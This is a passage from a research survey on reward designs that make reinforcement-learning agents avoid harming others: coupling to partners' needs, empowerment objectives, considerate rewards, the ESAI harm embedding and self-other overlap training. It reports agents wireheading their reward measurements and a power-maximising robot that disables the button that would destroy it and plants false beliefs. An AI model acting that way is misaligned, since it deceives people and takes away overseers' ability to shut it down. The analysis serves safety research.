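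The agents with the button were satisfied almost all the time, but their choices stayed close to random and they never learned the task. A likely reason is that once a need is near 0, picking up the key or opening the door barely reduces it, so these steps earn almost no reward. A coupled agent that could switch off its sense of a partner's hunger might fail to learn to feed it for the same reason. A penalty of 0.1 per press restored learning in all 20 runs, while a penalty of 0.01 did so in only 3. But the designer has to know about the button and write the penalty by hand.

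### Distress and concern

Psychologists have asked the same question about people. A person may help a sufferer to relieve their own distress or to make the sufferer better off, and the help looks the same either way. In-Mind's *Altruism* explains that researchers separate the two motives by varying how easily people can leave without helping. Leaving ends a person's own distress but does nothing for the sufferer, so people who help only to feel better should help less when they can easily leave. In more than half a dozen experiments, people with little empathic concern helped less when leaving was easy. People with strong concern generally went on helping, which suggests that they cared about the sufferer's condition itself.

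By this test, coupling as Yoshida and Man build it is a model of personal distress, which is also how they introduce it. Albarracin and colleagues say that λ stands for empathic concern and that they do not model shared feeling. Yet both formulas add a weighted term for the other agent. In a machine, that term models concern if it depends on the partner's actual condition, and distress if it depends on a signal the agent can change without changing the partner. In the prisoner's dilemma, the two moves determine the partner's payoff, so the agent cannot hide it from itself. A robot among people has to rely on its sensors and estimates, which it could change without changing the people's condition.

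*Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?* (2025) distinguishes wireheading, in which an agent interferes with the measurement of its reward, from exploiting a reward that measures the wrong thing. The remedy for exploitation is a better reward, but wireheading requires an architecture in which the agent cannot control its own reward signal.

The formula doesn't count a missing partner as a loss, so removing a suffering partner lowers the total drive. Ending the run when the Partner dies, as Yoshida and Man do, solves part of the problem. Metoyer's formula counts the drive at the end of a run as if it lasted for ever. A Partner that starves in the row of cells has a drive of 1 at the end, so its death counts in full. But painlessly ending the life of a well-fed Partner would add almost nothing to the total, and would save the Possessor the work of feeding it. The remedy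 is a hand-written penalty for this one event, which gives any dead or missing partner the highest possible drive. No living partner could then have a higher drive, so removing a partner would never lower its share of the total.

Looking away interferes with the measurement. Byrnes suggests how evolution dealt with a similar problem. If seeing a large spider were unpleasant but knowing that one was nearby were not, people could relieve the discomfort by closing their eyes. On Byrnes's account, the brain avoids this by predicting what the reward system would respond to, so merely believing that a spider is nearby is unpleasant too. A coupled agent could likewise base its reward on its best estimate of the partner's state instead of on what it currently sees. Suppose it last saw the Partner at −0.5 and then looked away for 100 steps. At a loss of 0.003 per step, the estimate falls to −0.8 and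 the drive rises from 0.25 to 0.64. The agent's reward over that time is −19.5, whereas it would have been 12.5 if an unseen need counted as 0. The network that makes the estimate must be trained only for accuracy. If reward could shape it, it might learn to estimate that the partner was fine regardless of the partner's actual state.

An agent that shares others' needs could attend to happier substitutes instead of helping, so it needs a fixed rule about whose needs count. Byrnes notes that, in theory, people should seek out things that seem happy and share in their joy, but finds few examples of this. An artificial agent that averaged the needs of everyone around it would have a strong incentive to do so. With one hungry partner, the average drive is 3.00, and adding nine contented dolls lowers it to 0.35. Summing the needs removes this incentive, because a drive is never below 0 and the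 dolls would raise the sum to 3.46. But the agent would then do best with as few partners as possible, so it would have a reason to keep newcomers away.

Coupling also leaves the learner open to deception. Byrnes points out that anyone who can convincingly fake emotion can easily manipulate a person who cares how others feel. In Yoshida and Man's experiments, a fixed network produced the expressions, so they could not be faked. A learner among people would need evidence that is harder to fake, such as whether the person has eaten.

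An agent that acts on an accurate measure of its partner's condition can still do things the partner would refuse. Byrnes observes that sympathy alone gives people some motive to slip an unhappy friend a drug that would cheer them up, or to stop someone from struggling with a task they find meaningful. Likewise, a coupled Possessor would have no incentive to avoid locking up a well-fed Partner, because the Partner's energy would stay near the set point. Correcting this requires measuring what the partner can do as well as how it feels.

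## Protecting another's options without knowing its goals

Some methods track what a co-player is able to do instead of how well it is doing. A learner that keeps paths clear and tools within reach leaves others free to pursue their plans, even if it doesn't know what those plans are. How well this works depends on how the designer counts options.

### Counting options on a small grid

Suppose two rooms of 2×2 cells are joined by a corridor one cell long. The co-player stands in the left room, in the cell next to the corridor. At each step it moves to a neighbouring cell or stays put. The learner can block the corridor by standing in it, or wait in an alcove that the co-player never uses.

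The simplest measure is the number of states the co-player can reach within n steps. A discounted count weights each state d steps away by γ^d, so distant states matter less.

Empowerment, a measure from 2005, is the largest amount of information that an agent's actions can carry about its future state. For an action sequence A and the state S reached n steps later, it is the maximum, over all ways of choosing A, of

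I(A; S) = H(S) − H(S | A)

where H(S) is the uncertainty about the future state and H(S | A) is what remains once the actions are known. The unit is the bit, the information needed to tell two equally likely possibilities apart. If actions have certain results, empowerment is the base-2 logarithm of the number of end states the agent can choose between.

| Measure of the co-player's options | Corridor free | Corridor blocked |
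|---|---|---|
| States within 2 steps | 6 | 4 |
| States within 4 steps | 9 | 4 |
| Discounted count, γ = 0.9 | 7.43 | 3.61 |
| Empowerment over 4 steps | 3.17 bits | 2 bits |

All these measures favour leaving the corridor free, whatever the co-player wants in the other room. They can give different results when outcomes are partly random. If a conveyor belt carries the co-player to one of eight cells at random, regardless of its actions, the co-player can reach eight states but its empowerment is 0.

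The horizon n also matters. A co-player in the far corner of the left room is three steps from the corridor, so it can reach four cells within two steps whether or not the learner blocks the corridor. A learner rewarded for the co-player's options at n = 2 therefore gains nothing by moving.

### An agent rewarded for another's choice

In *Learning Altruistic Behaviours in Reinforcement Learning without External Rewards*, Franzmeyer, Malinowski and Henriques (2021) trained an agent whose reward was the amount of choice another agent had. They measured choice in three ways: by the number of states the other agent could reach, by how unpredictable its future state was, and by how unpredictable its next action was. The third measure requires the least computation.

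The environments included grids where the trained agent could open a door for another agent or avoid blocking it in a dead end, a foraging game, and a game of tag in which it could protect the other agent from pursuers. Without being told the other's goal, the trained agent did about as well as agents explicitly trained to cooperate, and in some cases better. However, it could block the agent it was supposed to help if its horizon was too short.

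Unpredictability is a risky measure of how much choice an agent has. Suppose a hungry co-player is walking straight towards the only meal. Its next move is certain, so the measure that takes the least compute, the entropy of that move, is 0 bits, as if the co-player had no choice. If the learner takes the meal away and the co-player wanders off in any of four directions with equal probability, the score rises to 2 bits.

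### Assisting people without inferring what they want

Later work applied the idea to machines that assist people. In *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards*, Myers, Ellis and colleagues (2024) argue that an earlier method, which simulates random behaviour and measures how widely the end states vary, is hard to scale up and does not necessarily help people reach the states they want. They instead use effective empowerment, the discounted sum over time of the information that a person's actions carry about future states, given how the person actually behaves. The assistant learns representations that relate actions to the states that follow, and its reward is an estimate of this information. This method outperformed earlier ones on simple benchmarks and also worked in the cooperative cooking game Overcooked.

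Myers and colleagues also prove that, with a long enough horizon, effective empowerment sets a lower bound on the square of the person's average reward. The proof assumes that the person tends to choose better actions more often, that every state is reachable, and that the person's possible rewards are spread evenly over all states. The average is over everything the person might want, so the theorem gives no guarantee for someone who wants one particular thing. Effective empowerment is also 0 for a person who always does the same thing in a given state, so it has the same problem with the hungry co-player.

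*Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* (2025) applies the idea to a coding assistant. The assistant learns from existing human-written text to supply the longest continuation that a language model rates as sufficiently likely. Predictable text involves few choices, so the assistant writes the boilerplate and leaves the design decisions to the programmer.

Empowerment measures how much influence a person has, not whether they can get what they want. A room with 20 light switches and no way out gives 20 bits of empowerment, because the switches allow about a million combinations, while a room with four doors gives only 2 bits. Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig (2026), in *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power*, prove that an assistant maximising a person's empowerment can prefer giving them broad influence over irrelevant things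 to letting them reach every goal they might have. Rewiring a lift so that every button leads to the wrong floor leaves empowerment unchanged, even though passengers who don't know the wiring never get where they meant to go.

Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, therefore start from goals, but from all the goals a person might have rather than the one they actually have. For each possible goal g, the robot uses a model of human behaviour to estimate C(g), the discounted probability that the person would reach g if they tried. The person's power is

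I = log₂ Σ C(g)^ζ

where the sum runs over all possible goals, and ζ, which is above 1, favours reliable options over uncertain ones. If every cell on the grid is a possible goal, the co-player heads straight for whichever it wants, γ is 0.9 and ζ is 2, its power is 2.64 bits with the corridor free and 1.71 bits with it blocked. Light switches add nothing unless someone includes them among the goals.

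This measure takes human error into account, so adding options can reduce it. Suppose a person is 20 times as likely to pick the option they want as any other single option. If ζ = 2, their power is greatest with 19 options, and beyond that more frequent mistakes outweigh the benefit of more choice. Empowerment, by contrast, would always favour adding options.

Heitzig and Potham report no experiments, but *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (2025) tests a related objective in a small grid world. The robot was rewarded only for the person's power to reach any open cell, and it never guessed which cell the person wanted. In all five training runs, it learned to fetch a key, unlock a door and then move out of the way so that the person could pass.

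### Consideration for whoever comes next

In *Be Considerate*, Alizadeh Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues (2022) more directly add other agents' expected future return to the learner's reward. The learner acts first, and the others then use the environment, following fixed policies. When the learner finishes, it receives a bonus of γ α₂ F, where α₂ sets the weight given to the others' returns and F summarises the returns they can expect from the state the learner leaves behind. The learner is given several possible value functions and their probabilities, which represent uncertainty about who comes next and what they want.

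Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues tested this in a simulated kitchen against a learner that imagined doing the next cook's task itself. In the table, the first number is how many extra steps the learner took, and the second is how many extra steps the next cook needed.

| Learner | Salad | Peanuts | Salt | Cookies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Considers only its own reward | 0, task impossible | 0, task impossible | 0, task impossible | 0, 0 |
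| Imagines itself as the next cook | 1, 0 | 1, task impossible | 1, 1 | 1, −2 |
| Considers the next cook's return | 1, 0 | 2, 0 | 1, 0 | 1, −2 |

A learner that considered only its own reward left the fridge open, which spoiled the salad ingredients, while one that imagined itself as the next cook closed it. But the second learner had no allergies, so it wiped away the peanut residue without disinfecting the kitchen, and it was tall, so it put the salt on the top shelf. The robot makes a more serious version of this mistake when it judges the cat's need for heating by its own needs. In the cookie kitchen, both considerate learners turned the oven on for the next cook, which saved that cook two steps.

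The choice of F determines whether the learner only avoids harm or also helps. In another test, six agents wanted to play with a doll, one after another. A learner rewarded for the others' average return left the doll close to most of them. One rewarded for the worst-off agent's return left it where the farthest agent's walk was as short as possible. A third lost reward for making things worse than the initial state but gained none for improving on it. It did not move the doll, because doing so would have inconvenienced one of the six.

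Caring about one agent can leave another worse off. In a world with a garden on the shortest path, the garden's owner lost 20 in reward whenever someone crossed it. With the owner's weight α₂ set to 1, the learner walked around the garden. With α₂ set to 10, it also built a fence, at a penalty of 50, because a later passer-by crossing the garden would have reduced the learner's reward by 200. The fence made that passer-by take the longer route, even though the learner valued the passer-by as much as itself.

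Of the versions Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues tested, the one closest to protecting options ignores returns and depends only on which agents can still start a task. In the test, five agents needed a key to collect packages, and the learner received a reward of −1 for each step it took. With α₂ at 1, the learner left the key in the nearest place, which two of the five could reach. With α₂ at 5, it chose a place that four could reach, and at 25, a distant place that all five could reach.

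They acknowledge that wrong value functions could make the learner do harm, and that a learner that expects to lose reward for the state it leaves behind may avoid ever finishing. A negative α₂ would train an agent to harm others on purpose.

### When helping one person disempowers another

Most work on assistance involves one assistant and one person. Yang and colleagues added a bystander. In their 5 × 5 grids, a user and a bystander walk to goals, which reappear elsewhere once reached, and boxes can block their way. The assistant learns to move boxes for the user's benefit. Yang and colleagues measure harm by how far the bystander's effective empowerment, summed over the run, falls below what it would be with an assistant that acted at random. They estimate empowerment by trying each possible first action and then simulating two more steps in which everyone moves at random.

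Yang and colleagues trained assistants with two objectives, one to maximise the user's empowerment and the other to help the user reach an inferred goal. The table shows the share of 100 random layouts in which the bystander lost empowerment.

| What the assistant can do | Maximises the user's empowerment | Pursues the user's inferred goal |
|---|---|---|
| Push boxes next to it | 43% | 49% |
| Push and pull boxes next to it | 56% | 61% |
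| Move any box from anywhere | 31% | 58% |
| Move any box and freeze the bystander for three steps | 27% | 96% |

The difference between the objectives is statistically significant only in the last two rows. The layouts were the same for both objectives, so the difference comes from what the assistants learned. The goal-pursuing assistant repeatedly froze the bystander, and Yang and colleagues suspect that it treated the bystander's movements as noise that interfered with the user's goal. The other assistant estimated the user's empowerment assuming that the bystander moved at random, so it had less reason to freeze the bystander.

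Yang and colleagues also looked at the layouts where bystanders lost most. An assistant that could only push boxes pushed them towards the bystander's goal and then stood on that goal for the rest of the run. An assistant that could also pull boxes built a narrow passage out of them and stood in it, though not in every run. In another layout, the bystander began trapped in a corner by a box. The assistant could have freed it but left the box in place because the user's goals never appeared there.

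This last case counts as harm only because the baseline is an assistant that moves boxes at random, which will probably free the bystander eventually. The rates therefore include some failures to help. They also include small harms, because the paper's definition counts any loss of empowerment.

To address this, Yang and colleagues trained the assistant to maximise the sum of the user's and the bystander's empowerment. They tested it on 110 other layouts. In 106 of these, an assistant that served only the user had disempowered the bystander. The joint objective raised the bystander's empowerment in 52% of those 106 and made no significant difference in the rest. The bystander also earned more reward, but the user earned significantly less. Nothing in the environment justified weighting their empowerment equally. The assistant also has to know what every bystander can do, which is unrealistic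 in a crowd.

### No inferred reward, but a new reward

Measuring another's options requires neither a list of harmful events nor inverse reinforcement learning. But all these methods reward the agent for the measure, so they avoid reward shaping only in the loose sense. Heitzig and Potham mention that a designer could instead forbid any fall in human power, but that would be a constraint and might be impossible to satisfy.

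| Method | What the agent maximises | Where a harm signal enters | Who decided what counts as harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Altruistic agent (Franzmeyer and colleagues) | The other agent's choice | The reward | Whoever chose the measure, the horizon and the states that count |
| Effective empowerment (Myers and colleagues) | The influence of a person's actions on future states | The reward | Whoever chose how to describe states |
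| Human power (Heitzig and Potham) | People's long-term ability to reach possible goals | The reward | Whoever wrote the set of goals and the model of human behaviour |
| Considerate reward (Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues) | Its own return plus the others' expected return | The reward at the end | Whoever supplied the value functions |

The considerate reward may not avoid all the excluded methods. Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues gave the learner the right value functions, or a small set of possible ones. In a real kitchen, someone would have to write these functions or infer them from behaviour, and inferring them would bring back inverse reinforcement learning. The version that counts which tasks others can start needs less information, but someone still has to list the tasks.

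When an agent has a task of its own, its designer must also decide how much weight to give the other agent's options relative to the task reward. Suppose the learner receives a reward of 1 for each step it stands in the corridor, and its designer adds w times the co-player's empowerment at every step. Leaving the corridor free raises that empowerment by 1.17 bits, so the learner moves only if w is above about 0.85. The learner forgoes the extra reward at every step it blocks the corridor, whereas the homeostatic reward penalises a lasting injury only once. But if standing in the corridor gave a reward of 10 per step, w would have to exceed about 8.5, so a large enough task reward can outweigh the empowerment bonus, just as it can outweigh a fixed penalty.

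### When more options are worse

The case for protecting options depends on people being better off with more of them. Addiction is a counterexample. Suppose a person can reach eight states, and a drug dispenser would add a ninth. With the dispenser, the person scores higher on a count of physically reachable states, even once addicted, because an addict is still physically able to walk past it.

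The measure by Heitzig and Potham can reflect the damage because it depends on how the person is likely to behave. They expect their robot to provide the means of self-harm only if it predicts that the person will most probably not use them that way. As a rough illustration, suppose that the ninth option raises the person's power from 3 bits to 3.17, but that addiction would leave only two goals within reach, or 1 bit. If the robot averages power over the two outcomes, it provides the dispenser only if it puts the chance of addiction below about 8%. A robot that predicts badly will withhold wine from people who would have enjoyed it. It may also withhold wine from someone who understands the risk and accepts it.

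Dangerous tools can increase one person's options at another's expense. Suppose two people have 3 bits of power each, and a weapon would give its owner 4 bits and leave the other with 2. An assistant devoted to the owner hands it over. An assistant that adds up their power is indifferent, because the total is 6 either way. Heitzig and Potham combine people's power by the formula

P = −log₂ Σ 2^(−ξI)

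where the sum runs over people and a larger ξ gives more protection to those with the least power. With ξ = 1, the weapon lowers P from 2 to 1.68, so the robot keeps it. The protection has a limit, though. Suppose everyone has 1 bit and the robot can take away one person's last bit to benefit others. With ξ = 1, no gain to one other person can justify this, but a large enough gain to two others can.

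When agents are rivals, protecting one agent's options can mean restricting another's. In the game of tag, the altruistic agent helps the agent being chased by getting in the way of its pursuers, which reduces their options. If its reward also included the pursuers' options, it would have less reason to intervene. Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues suggest giving negative weight to options the learner dislikes, such as a deer's option to eat the vegetables in a garden, so that the learner would build a fence. A designer still has to decide in each case whose options to protect, because counting reachable states doesn't determine this.

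A robot that makes people more capable also has a reason to protect itself. In a simplified model, Heitzig and Potham find that their robot usually lets a person pause it but disables the button that would destroy it, because losing its help would permanently reduce the person's power. They also expect it might give people false beliefs about one another where true beliefs would make their goals harder to reach. They are not sure that either behavior is undesirable, since the robot would do these things only when they increased people's power overall. But a person who wants to get rid of the robot loses that option when it disables the button.

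Some harms do not reduce the co-player's options. Hurting it with a shove or frightening it changes none of the numbers on the grid, as long as it can still walk. A designer could reward the learner for the co-player's condition as well as its options, but would then have to decide how to weigh pain against options measured in bits.

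## Networks that predict harm internally

A designer can also build a prediction of harm into the agent's own network and use it to guide learning. The clearest attempt is Embedded Safety-Aligned Intelligence (ESAI). Rathva, Srivastava and Mishra (2025) presented it as a theory, without experiments, in *Embedded Safety-Aligned Intelligence via Differentiable Internal Alignment Embeddings*, and Rathva and Mishra reported a first test in May 2026. They contrast ESAI with reward shaping, constraints and inverse reinforcement learning, and claim that the agent's internal representations, rather than an external signal, push it to avoid harm.

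### From a forecast to a penalty

Each agent carries a vector E, the internal alignment embedding. The authors intend its length to measure the harm the agent is likely to cause, with 0 standing for none. After every step the agent updates the vector by

E′ = γ_E E + g(z, a, r) − α Σ L_ij E_j

where g is a trained network that takes in the agent's observation z, its action a and its own reward r. The factor γ_E makes old events fade. At the suggested value of 0.9, the effect of one event falls to about a third after ten steps. The last term mixes in the vectors of neighbouring agents.

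A second network predicts the next vector for each action the agent could take. After the agent acts, the algorithm compares the prediction for that action with the vector that followed and corrects the network. For the actions the agent did not take, the prediction is an extrapolation.

The algorithm then builds a reference for what a low-harm choice would have led to. It averages the forecasts for all actions, weighting each by exp(−length of the forecast / τ) and scaling the weights to add up to 1. This is a softmin, a smooth version of picking the action with the shortest forecast. The temperature τ sets how smooth it is, and training gradually lowers τ. The "alignment regret" is the squared distance between the agent's actual vector and this reference, plus κ times the average length of its neighbours' vectors.

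As an invented example, suppose there are no neighbours and the vector has a single component, accurately forecast as 0 for helping and 2 for stealing.

| Temperature τ | Reference | Regret after helping | Regret after stealing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.90 | 0.81 | 1.21 |
| 1 | 0.24 | 0.06 | 3.10 |
| 0.01 | 0 | 0 | 4 |

At a high temperature the reference lies almost midway between the two forecasts, so the regret hardly separates them. At a low temperature only stealing has a regret. The agent's reward for training is then

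r′ = r − λ × regret

where λ sets the strength of the penalty.

Three further parts surround this core. The first, attention gating, multiplies each feature of the agent's observation by a weight that depends on E, so that an agent expecting to do harm could pay more attention to a co-player in distress. The second is a memory that records which values of E occurred together with which features. It fades by 2% per step at the suggested settings. It feeds into the forecasts and could help the agent connect a harm with something that happened much earlier.

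The third part, diffusion, spreads the vectors between neighbouring agents, and more strongly between agents with similar learned identities. Rathva and Mishra recognise that this could produce favouritism within groups, so they add a term to the training objective to discourage it. The neighbour term in the regret also has an odd effect, because a neighbour's vector represents the harm the neighbour is likely to cause, not the harm it suffers. An agent therefore loses reward for standing next to a thief, whatever it does itself, but loses nothing extra for standing next to the victim.

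### One experiment with two actions

Rathva and Mishra tested ESAI in an environment called Moral Temptation, where an agent chooses between HELP, which earns it a reward of 1 and benefits its neighbours, and STEAL, which earns it 5. They trained each version with one or two random seeds. One baseline was plain PPO, which learns only from the agent's own reward. Another was a form of constrained reinforcement learning that penalised the regret but had no internal embedding.

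| Method | λ | Share of choices that were HELP | Agent's reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 0 | 6.5% | 473 |
| Constrained baseline | 2 | 0.35% | 480 |
| ESAI | 0.05 | 6.8% | 473 |
| ESAI | 0.078 | 5.0% | 480 |
| ESAI | 0.08 | 58.7% | 265 |
| ESAI | 0.085 | 100% | 96 |
| ESAI | 0.5 to 10 | 100% | 94 to 96 |

Reward fell from about 480 to 96, a factor of five, which is just the ratio between the two payoffs. "Harm" here means choosing the action labelled STEAL, because the experiment did not measure how much the neighbours gained or lost.

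Rathva and Mishra describe the jump between λ = 0.08 and 0.085 as a phase transition, and suggest that a designer only has to set λ above the threshold. A hand-written penalty would produce the same pattern. If every theft carried a fixed penalty, the best policy would be to steal every time when the penalty was below 4 and to help every time when it was above 4. Raising the penalty further would change nothing, because an agent that never steals never incurs it. With a penalty near 4, the two actions would be worth almost the same, and the agent would choose almost at random. ESAI did so at λ = 0.08, where the entropy (randomness) of its choices was 0.672, close to the maximum of 0.693 for two actions.

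The flat results up to λ = 10 also depend on the game. Rathva and colleagues had predicted that a λ above 1 would make agents too cautious. Moral Temptation cannot test this prediction because it has no harmless action that an overcautious agent might wrongly avoid.

### Where a penalty is computed, and whether there is one

Strictly speaking, ESAI does use reward shaping, because it subtracts the regret from the reward. Rathva and colleagues label this step "Shape reward" in their training algorithm. The shaping isn't potential-based, and they acknowledge that ESAI gives up the guarantee of leaving the best policy unchanged. It has to give this up because the best policy in Moral Temptation is to steal.

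A penalty computed inside a network is still a penalty. If one designer writes a rule that subtracts 5 from the reward for every theft, and another trains a network to output that same penalty, the policy receives the same rewards and learns the same behaviour. *Counterfactually Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also subtracts a penalty. It defines an action's utility as its outcome minus β times an estimate of how often the action does harm compared with a reference action, and calls β the "penalty parameter".

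As Rathva and colleagues describe it, ESAI also fails the loose reading, because they assume an externally defined harm signal. But none of the published equations uses that signal. The network g takes in the agent's observation, action and own reward, and the forecasting network learns only to predict the vector that g produces. Rathva and colleagues also write that the vector is trained without explicit harm labels. They name a loss for training g but do not define it, and the public code may contain a harm term that the equations lack.

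If it does not, Balogh's theorem applies: swapping the labels of which action hurts the neighbours would leave training unchanged. The vector could still distinguish STEAL from HELP, because STEAL brings a reward of 5 and HELP a reward of 1, but the agent would then have learned to avoid large rewards rather than harm. Adding a third action that gives a reward of 5 and hurts nobody would settle this, because an agent that predicts harm should choose it every time.

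An internal penalty also carries a risk that an external one avoids, because the agent's own learning may alter it. One of ESAI's objectives favours short vectors, which a network can produce either by causing no harm or by predicting none. Rathva and colleagues foresee a related failure, in which the forecasting network learns what the policy will do instead of what harm will result. To counter this, they compute the forecasts with a copy of the network that moves only 0.5% of the way towards the current version at each update. This delays the policy's influence on its own penalty but does not remove it. Balogh removes it by preventing updates from the agent's own reward from reaching the learned measure of care.

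### A threshold the figures do not explain

The reported size of the penalty does not explain the result. STEAL gives 4 more reward than HELP, so if a penalty on each theft changes the agent's choice, λ times the regret has to reach 4. With the threshold for λ between 0.08 and 0.085, the regret for stealing would have to be about 47 to 50.

Rathva and Mishra report a regret of 3.63 for stealing and about 0 for helping. At λ = 0.085, this regret lowers the reward for STEAL from 5 to about 4.69, while the reward for HELP is 1. The reported regret is a plain distance, but the reward formula uses its square, about 13.2, which lowers the reward for STEAL to 3.88. An agent comparing these rewards would keep stealing in either case. It would stop only if λ exceeded 1.1 with the unsquared figure, or 0.3 with the squared one.

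Penalties in later steps could make up the rest. A theft leaves a trace in E that fades by a tenth per step, and the forecasts might miss this trace because the forecasting network does not receive E directly. If they missed it completely, the penalties for one theft, discounted at 0.99 per step, would total 2.8 with the plain distance, which is less than 4, or 5.7 with the square, which is more. PPO implementations also often rescale rewards, which would shrink the gap of 4. The paper reports neither the penalties in later steps nor any rescaling during training.

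### Missing controls

Rathva and Mishra did not compare ESAI with a plain penalty, r′ = r − λ × harm, or with an intrinsic reward such as inequity aversion, so they acknowledge that they cannot tell whether the internal architecture adds anything to penalising harm directly. They also did not test the components by removing them one at a time. They recommend running more seeds to check whether the threshold is real, and testing on established multi-agent games. Their environment has two actions and no real interaction between agents, so it barely tests diffusion or the safeguard against favouritism.

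Their evidence for the architecture is the failure of the constrained baseline, which they treat as preliminary because the baseline differs from ESAI in several ways at once. The baseline's λ of 2 is another reason for doubt. At that weight, any signal above 2 per theft would have cancelled the advantage of stealing, and the regret reported for ESAI was 3.63. So either the baseline's signal was no higher than 2, or the policy failed to learn from it. If the signal was a simple count of 1 per theft, STEAL was still worth 3, so the baseline behaved correctly and its failure shows only that its penalty was too small.

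A plain penalty would probably match ESAI in Moral Temptation, since both can reach 100% helping and the game rewards nothing beyond that. The comparison would be informative in a game where harm arrives late, or where the designer labels some harms during training and tests the agent on others. If ESAI caused less harm there for the same task reward, its internal machinery would justify the computation it needs, which Rathva and Mishra put at about 4.5 times that of PPO in a typical case.

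Removing the parts one at a time would show which of them matter. The most informative test would keep the whole architecture but set λ to 0, which removes the penalty. The agent could still use attention and memory to predict harm, but it would gain nothing by avoiding it. If it still stole, the penalty would be the reason the full system avoids stealing. If it helped, ESAI would have produced behavior that reward shaping, constraints and inverse reinforcement learning do not explain.

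### What a learned predictor could add

A learned penalty can still be better than a hand-written one. The most useful evidence comes from research on agents that avoid harm to themselves. Lipton, Azizzadenesheli and colleagues (2016), in *Combating Reinforcement Learning's Sisyphean Curse with Intrinsic Fear*, found that a deep Q-network can keep repeating a disaster it has already learned to avoid. The network trains on a store of recent experience, so once it behaves safely, the disasters drop out of the store, the network forgets them, and its policy drifts back. Their example is a self-driving car that has to hit a few pedestrians from time to time to remember not to. A large negative reward does not help, because the network forgets that too.

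A separate "fear model" predicts the probability of a catastrophe within a set number of steps. It keeps its own permanent store of dangerous states and trains on equal numbers of dangerous and safe ones. The algorithm multiplies the predicted probability by a weight and subtracts the result from the Q-learning target. In a game where the reward rises towards the edge of a cliff, agents with ordinary networks kept falling off, while every agent with a fear model stopped falling within 14 runs. Training the ordinary network more often on its past catastrophes did not stop the falls.

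The benefit was less consistent in harder games. In the Atari game Seaquest, the fear model raised the score but left the rate of catastrophes about the same. Lipton and colleagues call their method "a learned reward shaping". It still requires someone to recognise catastrophes after they happen.

Forecasting also helps connect a harm with the act that caused it when the two are far apart in time. Suppose a theft in Moral Temptation starves its victim 100 steps later, and the designer has set a penalty of 10 for starvation. With a discount factor of 0.99, that penalty is worth only 3.7 at the time of the theft, less than the 4 gained by stealing. A predictor that predicted the starvation and applied the full penalty of 10 immediately would prevent the theft. The designer could raise the penalty instead, but would need to know the length of the delay to choose its size.

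A harm predictor can warn too late if it predicts only a few steps ahead. When Lipton and colleagues taught an agent to balance a pole on a cart, a fear model with a short range sometimes gave its warning when the pole was already certain to fall, so they extended the range to 20 steps. ESAI predicts one step ahead and relies on its memory for the rest. Rathva and colleagues sketch a version that predicts the results of whole sequences of actions, but the number of sequences grows quickly, reaching 7,776 with six actions and five steps.

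The greatest potential advantage of these networks is that they may respond to new situations that resemble known harms, whereas a hand-written penalty covers only the events its designer listed. In *Avoiding Death through Fear Intrinsic Conditioning*, Sanchez, Sahin and colleagues (2025) trained a network on a few short sequences of images leading to danger, which stood in for a parent's warnings. The agent lost intrinsic reward when its recent observations resembled these examples, and it learned to avoid fatal states in a simulated street without first dying in them. Changing the threshold for the fear response produced a range of behaviour that Sanchez and colleagues compare to anxiety disorders, so an agent can also generalise too far.

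This kind of generalisation works when the new danger looks like an old one. Rathva and colleagues propose a harder test for harm to others, in which the predictor is trained on victims' distress and tested on the depletion of a shared resource, or trained on collisions and tested on unfairness. A player stripping an orchard looks nothing like a player running into somebody, so a network that recognised both as harm would have learned something more general than resemblance. Rathva and Mishra's experiment included only one kind of theft, so it did not attempt this test.

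## Training the network to represent self and other alike

A designer can leave the reward alone and change the network's internal features instead. If a network processes a co-player's situation much as it processes its own, whatever it has learned to seek or avoid for itself may carry over to the co-player. *Towards Safe and Honest AI Agents with Neural Self-Other Overlap* (Carauleanu, Vaiana and colleagues, 2024) turns this idea into a training method and tests it on three language models and in a small game where the reward favours harm throughout.

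### Two passes through one network

As a network processes an input, each of its units produces a number called its activation. Self-other overlap is the similarity between a network's activations on inputs about itself and its activations on inputs about another agent. To increase this overlap, Carauleanu and colleagues run the network on a pair of matching inputs, one about itself and one about another agent, and adjust its weights to reduce the mean squared difference between the two sets of activations.

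Suppose three units produce 0.9, 0.2 and 0.5 in the pass about the network itself, and 0.1, 0.2 and 0.9 in the pass about the other agent. The differences are 0.8, 0 and 0.4, and the mean of their squares is 0.27. Training pulls the first and third pairs together and leaves the second alone. If all the differences fell to 0 at a layer through which all the information passes, the later layers would receive the same numbers in both cases, and the network would respond the same way to both.

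An agent that could not tell itself from others would fail at most tasks, so in the game Carauleanu and colleagues added a term that preserves performance. Training reduces

MSE(A_self, A_other) + MSE(v_now, v_before)

where MSE is the mean squared difference and A_self and A_other are the activations from the two passes. The agent's current movement is v_now, and v_before is the movement it would have made in the same situation before overlap training began. They compare this second term to the one that keeps a language model close to its original version during training on human feedback. Their language-model experiments had no such term.

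### Kidney donors and people with psychopathic traits

The idea comes from neuroscience. Carauleanu and colleagues cite two theories that people understand others' feelings partly through the neural responses that accompany their own. "Extraordinary altruists", people who have made great sacrifices for others, show more overlap between self and other in the anterior insula, a brain region involved in empathy. People with psychopathic traits show less overlap in response to pain. Carauleanu and colleagues also cite findings that altruists lie less when a lie would harm somebody, and that people with psychopathic traits are more likely to deceive and manipulate.

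*Increased similarity of neural responses to experienced and empathic distress* (2019) reports brain scans of people who had donated a kidney to a stranger, taken while they waited for and felt pain and while they watched a stranger do the same. The donors' responses to their own fear and to the stranger's fear were more alike than those of a comparison group. For pain itself, the donors differed from the comparison group only when they had not been prompted to empathise.

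These studies compare groups of people who differ in many ways, so they don't show that increasing someone's overlap would make that person kinder or more honest. According to *Pain Processing in a Social Context* (2017), people with psychopathic traits tend to feel their own pain differently, which may partly explain their low overlap. Li, Racey and colleagues (2025), in *Individual differences in vicarious pain as a shift in the self–other boundary*, call the evidence that felt and observed pain share neural resources inconsistent. The human findings are a reason to try the method, but they give little guidance on whether it should work in a machine.

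### Luring a co-player into a trap

The game is a modified version of Physical Deception. A blue agent and a red agent move around an area with two landmarks, a goal and a fake. Both agents earn reward for approaching the goal, and the fake traps the red agent if it gets there. Only the blue agent can tell the landmarks apart, so the red agent follows it. Each agent sees the other's position only within a set distance, and they start within that distance.

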